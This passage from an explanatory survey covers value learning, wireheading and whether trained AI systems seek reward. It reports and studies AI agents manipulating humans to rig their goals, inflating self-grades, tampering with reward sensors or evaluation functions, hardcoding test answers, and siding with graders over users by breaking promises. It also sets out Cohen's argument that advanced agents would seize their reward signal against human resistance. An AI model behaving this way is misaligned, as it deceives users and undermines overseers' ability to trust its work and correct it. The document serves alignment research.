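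But formula (3) does not require $P_2$ to behave like an ordinary rational belief. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) showed that under a bad rule for $P_2$, an agent can prefer not to learn which utility function is right. His agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It gives probability 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths, and it has worked out that if it asks which is right, the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it does not ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and killing three people scores 1.5, so it kills them without asking.

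Armstrong turned Dewey's footnote into a requirement that, whatever the agent does, the expected later probability of each utility function must equal its present probability. This requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one option, cake or death, but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It knows that if it asks which option is right, it will be told the one it can make only one of. Cake and death are symmetrical here, so asking leaves the expected probability of each at 0.5. But the agent expects a utility of 1.5 if it does not ask and 1 if it does. Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement so that it must also hold conditional on any fact, such as the fact that the agent can make three cakes.

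### Rigging

A milder example shows how much depends on $P_2$. Suppose a learner can pursue an easy goal, worth 10 if the human wants it, or a hard goal, worth 4 if the human wants it. The human is equally likely to want either, and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. If the learner asks honestly and does as the human says, its expected value is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$.

The learner could instead manipulate the human into saying "easy". If $P_2$ is updated as though the answer were honest, the easy goal becomes certain and the learner expects 10. If $P_2$ accounts for the fact that the human would have said "easy" in either case, the probabilities stay at 0.5 and pursuing the easy goal is worth 5. Both learners follow formula (3), but the one with the first $P_2$ manipulates the human and the one with the second asks.

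*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it may settle on. The first learner's process is riggable because that average is an equal mixture of the two goals if the learner asks honestly, and the easy goal alone if the learner uses manipulation.

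Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her and scores 9, because asking the father leads to a score of 1. A riggable learner may therefore take an action that is worse by the standard of every goal it is considering, because that action leaves it with an easier goal.

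Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The riggable agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 because it still gave each career a probability of one half. Under the correct goal, it scored −0.1, while an agent that went straight for the doctor's stethoscope scored 0.9.

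An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if the other side wins. With or without the reversal, the agent has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half chance of being rewarded for a black win, so Dewey's footnote holds. The agent still reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

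Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, calling a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. Learning the goal is then like learning any other fact. One way to achieve this is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent whose goal is whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write it itself, but it cannot change a goal defined as what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

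Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, designers must therefore decide much more in advance, which value learning was meant to help them avoid.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter had tried restricting the agent's actions in 2016. In their *value reinforcement learning*, reward is evidence about an unknown utility function. If a state $s$ comes with reward $r$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$. Without restrictions on its actions, this agent simply maximizes reward, because all the remaining functions give the state the value $r$, and so their average is also $r$.

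For example, a chess-playing agent might give probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores losing as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can lose the game and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. That "evidence" rules out the first function, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth 1.

Everitt and Hutter's constraint compares two predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, according to the agent's present beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every reward in every state that the action might lead to. The tampered sensor is certain to report 1, but $C$ gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the trick. For the permitted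 actions, the expected score becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the present probability of utility function $u$. The reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. Losing now scores −1/3 and the neutral position scores 0.

The constraint is attractive because designers do not have to list the forbidden tricks. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter left open how well the result holds if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. This matters because no machine could compute the sums in formula (3) for a realistic task, so any practical value learner has to approximate them. If it then picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will tend to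 pick plans whose estimates are too high.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

In 2017 Demski divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem concerns an agent that can tamper with the part of itself that calculates utility. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer solves it, because it judges any tampering by its present utility function. (Deceived sensors do not fit neatly into either problem, since an intact utility function can still receive a false picture.)

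The hard problem arises because nobody can write down human values and install them in the agent. The agent must instead refer to values that exist in people, and people can change. *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that designers must define how much a human likes a plan, and that the agent can usually manipulate whatever they define.

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is for its owner to be satisfied with the room. It could clean the floor, or it could persuade the owner to like dust. If the persuasion works, the owner is sincerely satisfied, and the robot has neither covered its camera nor altered $U$. The designers could tell the robot to go by what the owner would have wanted without its influence. But then it would also have to ignore a change of mind caused by true and useful information it had given the owner, such as that the usual polish was ruining the floor. Designers therefore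 need a way to distinguish informing people from manipulating them.

Demski also discussed agents that choose each action by how much a human would approve of it, instead of planning to maximize approval overall. Such an agent has no long-term plan that would benefit from changing the human. However, it depends on a learned model of human approval that may be wrong, and it has to compete with systems that plan ahead.

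## Whether trained systems seek reward, 2022 to 2026

Dewey's formulas state what an agent maximizes. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until its behaviour earns more reward, without writing such a formula into it, and then have to find out what it aims at, if anything. Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners "by definition, act to maximize their expected observed rewards". That is true by definition of any agent that follows formula (1), but for a trained network it is an empirical claim that may be false.

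### What reward does during training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is generally false, starting from how training uses reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, a network with parameters $\theta$ receives an input $x$ and produces an action $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The action earns a reward $r$, and the training program changes the parameters:

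$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $b$ is the average recent reward, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The network becomes more likely to do $y$ after similar inputs if the reward is above average, and less likely if it is below. Unlike in formula (1), $r$ appears only in the training program, and the network need not observe or predict it.

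Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so the presses strengthen those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but on Turner's account this gives it no motive to seize the button. Pressing the button itself would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that aims to put trash away can foresee that it would then put less away.

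That last step is Dewey's defence of the observation-utility maximizer, applied to a goal that training produced instead of one that designers wrote. It has the same drawback. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such a robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. One argument for expecting such agents is that certain algorithms provably converge on the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replied that these proofs don't apply to real machines, because real machines don't try every action. A robot that did would soon destroy itself, and if it never tries seizing its reward, training never reinforces doing so.

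Another argument for reward-seeking, that training selects for high reward, applies equally to seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly care about other things.

These replies refute the claim that trained systems seek reward "by definition", because they show that reward-seeking is not guaranteed. They are much weaker evidence that it is unlikely, since wanting reward is one of the motives that would produce rewarded behaviour. Turner thought that such a motive would form late and stay secondary.

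Turner accepted Dewey's diagnosis of AIXI but denied that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. In 2023 Turner narrowed the essay's scope to methods that, like REINFORCE, adjust behaviour directly without planning with a model of the world. The writer Gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, as *when is reward ever the optimization target* records. Much depends on the algorithm. A program that learns to predict reward and then picks the plan with the highest prediction is close to formula (1), whatever one concludes about REINFORCE.

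### What feedback cannot correct

A critic put the same objection to Demski, quoting Dewey's sentence and guessing that the 2011 paper was wrong in nearly all its key claims. Demski conceded that the definition of a reinforcement learner does not imply that it tries to control its reward, and agreed that claiming otherwise was a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern.

Demski's own explanation is that feedback can never penalize a system for pursuing the feedback process itself. Suppose a robot earns reward when its camera shows a clean floor. One version of the robot aims at clean floors, and an equally capable version aims at clean camera images. Because the camera determines the reward, the second version earns at least as much as the first whenever they behave differently. Further training therefore cannot teach the robot to prefer clean floors to clean images.

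The critic answered that timing may matter more than the content of the feedback. If the robot comes to value clean floors before it knows anything about its training, pursuing that goal may already earn the reward, so training may do little to strengthen a later interest in camera images. Demski doubted this, though with low confidence, arguing that large networks behave roughly as if every hypothesis were available from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference. The critic thought this argument went too far, because a robot that already valued clean floors could learn about its training and then switch off its own learning.

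Demski and the critic could both be right. Training cannot remove the error Demski describes, but a network might never make it, for the reasons the critic gives. Reward seeking, which Dewey treated as certain, is then a risk whose size depends on how networks learn.

### The case that advanced agents would seek reward

Cohen and colleagues think that the risk is very high for sufficiently advanced agents that plan over the long term. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen defends the six assumptions behind their 2022 paper. Slightly simplified, they are:

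1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal, as opposed to whatever the designers meant the signal to represent.
4. It can cheaply test which of these two hypotheses is right.
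5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four lead the agent to consider the physical signal as its goal and to experiment with it. The last two are about whether it could take control of the signal while people tried to stop it.

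Cohen allows exceptions. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably assume that reward comes from winning at chess, because the alternative, that reward comes from a memory cell in a computer somewhere on Earth, takes far more information to specify. But an agent that does useful work in the real world needs a model of that world anyway, so the second hypothesis adds little complexity. An agent that cares only about the near future may violate the fourth assumption, because any experiment uses up a larger share of the time it cares about.

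Cohen also answered the objection that advanced agents won't be trying to get reward. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent must work out what raises the score and then do it. An agent that earns high reward in a wide variety of settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen argued that once the agent had found that this works, it would at least consider doing the same elsewhere.

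The example shows that the ability exists, but it is weaker evidence of a general motive. A person can play for points all evening and lose interest in them when the game ends. The game also displays its score, whereas in REINFORCE the network need not receive the reward in any form.

*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) gives some evidence that such a motive can spread. Che and Wu studied agents that can see a measure of their own success, such as a balance or a score. They found that reinforcement learning can make an agent pursue this number in domains it did not train on, and do worse at the real task as a result. A habit tied to one task would not carry over like this, so the agent seems to have learned to aim at the number. But the experimenters displayed that number to the agent, so the result does not show that an agent would seek a reward signal it cannot see.

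### Rewards that an agent can set for itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

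- In the *control* condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the *selfgrade* condition, the model's grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounted for about 0.55 of the inflation, and letting the grade set the reward added the other 0.37. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

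The models wireheaded, but they could have learned to do so without aiming at reward. A high grade is a short piece of text that the training program always rewarded, and the update rule makes any such text more probable. The same procedure would have taught the models to end every answer with the word "Tuesday" if that had earned a reward of 1. Testing whether they wanted reward would require offering it in a form that training had not already reinforced.

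An experiment by Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, separates the two possibilities more clearly, because its agents wireheaded and lost reward by doing so. In the main task, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, with a deduction for slowness. The agent also has three simulated needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows with every step. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the agent earns extra reward whenever $D$ falls:

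$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 reward from the needs over a whole episode. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives the full 0.75. Using it again gains nothing overall, because a need has to grow before the action can relieve it, and the agent loses as much reward while the need grows as it gains when the need is relieved.

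The agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action available and in 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in 20 of 20 without it.

A reward maximizer in Dewey's sense would not have failed in this way. Metoyer computed what good plans would earn on 200 layouts of each task. Pressing once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46 on every layout, about twice the maximum an agent could earn without solving it. The calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a small area. But agents with the same narrow view usually solved the task when they could not tamper.

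The agents with the reset action kept choosing almost at random. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset about once every seven steps, which is enough to collect nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. In one of the configurations, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in every run, because these agents were poor at pursuing reward.

Other agents in the study, which had no reset action, learned to drop the key and pick it up again because each pick-up relieved a need, while their other two needs kept growing. Their discounted total reward averaged −0.94, far less than they would have earned by walking to the goal. This behaviour is easier to explain as a result of what training had reinforced than as the pursuit of total reward.

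### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking by large commercial models attracted much more attention, and many people took it as evidence against Turner's position. Turner replied in a later post, published as TurnTrout, that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to software tests directly into a program instead of solving the problem. In *reward optimization*, which includes deliberate wireheading, a model tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. Turner argued that almost all the reward hacking seen in frontier models was specification gaming.

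TurnTrout observed that in several examples from OpenAI's report on reward hacking in one of its reasoning models, the model does not mention reward. It seems to aim at passing the tests, which training had regularly rewarded. This behaviour is goal-directed in a sense, but the goal does not seem to be reward itself.

Turner's other main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence against a general drive to tamper in the model Anthropic tested. It is less informative about models that pursue reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledged that nobody could reliably test for those.

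In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks that included opportunities to skip a verification step, infer an answer from stray information, or tamper with functions that affect the evaluation. A model might take any of these shortcuts because similar ones had been rewarded before, or because it had worked out what the grader would reward, so counting shortcuts also does not settle whether trained systems seek reward.

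Turner also withdrew one of the original 2022 arguments, that a network would form its main goals before it had a concept of reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. To refute the prediction, a trained system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and also try to influence the reward signal.

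### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) tests for reward-seeking more directly. It changes a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and then looks for changes in its behaviour. The method trains two copies of a model on invented documents. In an example from OpenAI, the first copy's documents state that graders reward one style of writing a repeated operation in code, while European Union law requires another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. Both copies then write code, and the method measures the difference in how often they use the first style.

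If a model always follows the grader's preferences, the first copy uses that style every time and the second never does, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If the model has a fixed habit, both copies write the same way and the gap is zero. The test can therefore distinguish between these two explanations, which evidence of reward hacking alone cannot do.

The researchers applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or developers, and the tendency grew during training. Apollo Research reports that, in a scenario where the model could break a promise, an earlier version did so 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For a later version,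 the figures were 87% and 9%.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a system that aims at what it believes its grader rewards. The model's behaviour reversed when it read different documents, which a rote habit would not do, and the model often stated its choice in its written reasoning. The finding does not quite refute Turner's prediction, because the model adapts its behaviour to the grader without interfering with the reward signal. It also comes from unfinished versions of one model.

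The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to reward-hack. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86%, compared with 33% for the original model. This result weakens Turner's division, because rewarding specification gaming may teach a model to pay attention to the grader as well as to repeat the particular trick.

The test still does not show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, as Dewey's reward maximizer values reward, or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes related motives, including a wish to be the model that developers select for deployment. A model with that aim would give up reward whenever doing so improved its chances of selection. It would behave the same as a reward maximizer on most training tasks, but the two could behave very differently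 after training.

### How current training compares with Dewey's designs

Most of a frontier model's training involves no reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that the main method is training the model to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning remains important. Developers then often use a *reward model*, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. Its training uses people's judgements as evidence about what they want, which is part of what Dewey's value learner was meant to do.

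It also inherits the problem of deciding what those judgements are evidence for. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Someone might prefer a cleaning robot that visits every room, because visiting rooms usually leads to a clean house. A reward model trained on that preference may reward the visits themselves, and a robot trained on its scores could learn to visit every room without cleaning.

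The larger difference is that a value learner uses its utility functions whenever it acts, whereas a reward model typically scores answers while the main network is in training. Developers then deploy the main network, which need not contain or use the reward model. The usual reward model also doesn't keep track of several competing accounts of what people want, so the system lacks the sandwich drone's reason to phone and ask.

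Written statements of values play a similar role in training. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes its own answers using written principles, and developers use the results as training data. The principles affect the network's later behaviour through changes to its parameters, but no part of the system is guaranteed to check a plan against them, so they differ from a utility function written in plain language. If the model's own assessments also contribute to its reward, the setup begins to resemble Africa and Ting's selfgrade condition.

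Dewey's argument against self-modification therefore applies only partly to trained networks. A trained network might have learned goals that it uses to judge changes to itself, as Turner's trash-collecting robot would, but its developers cannot find those goals by reading the code. Programs that play chess or Go come closer to formula (2), because they search through possible continuations and score them. Their designers can write down the goal because the rules of the game define a win.
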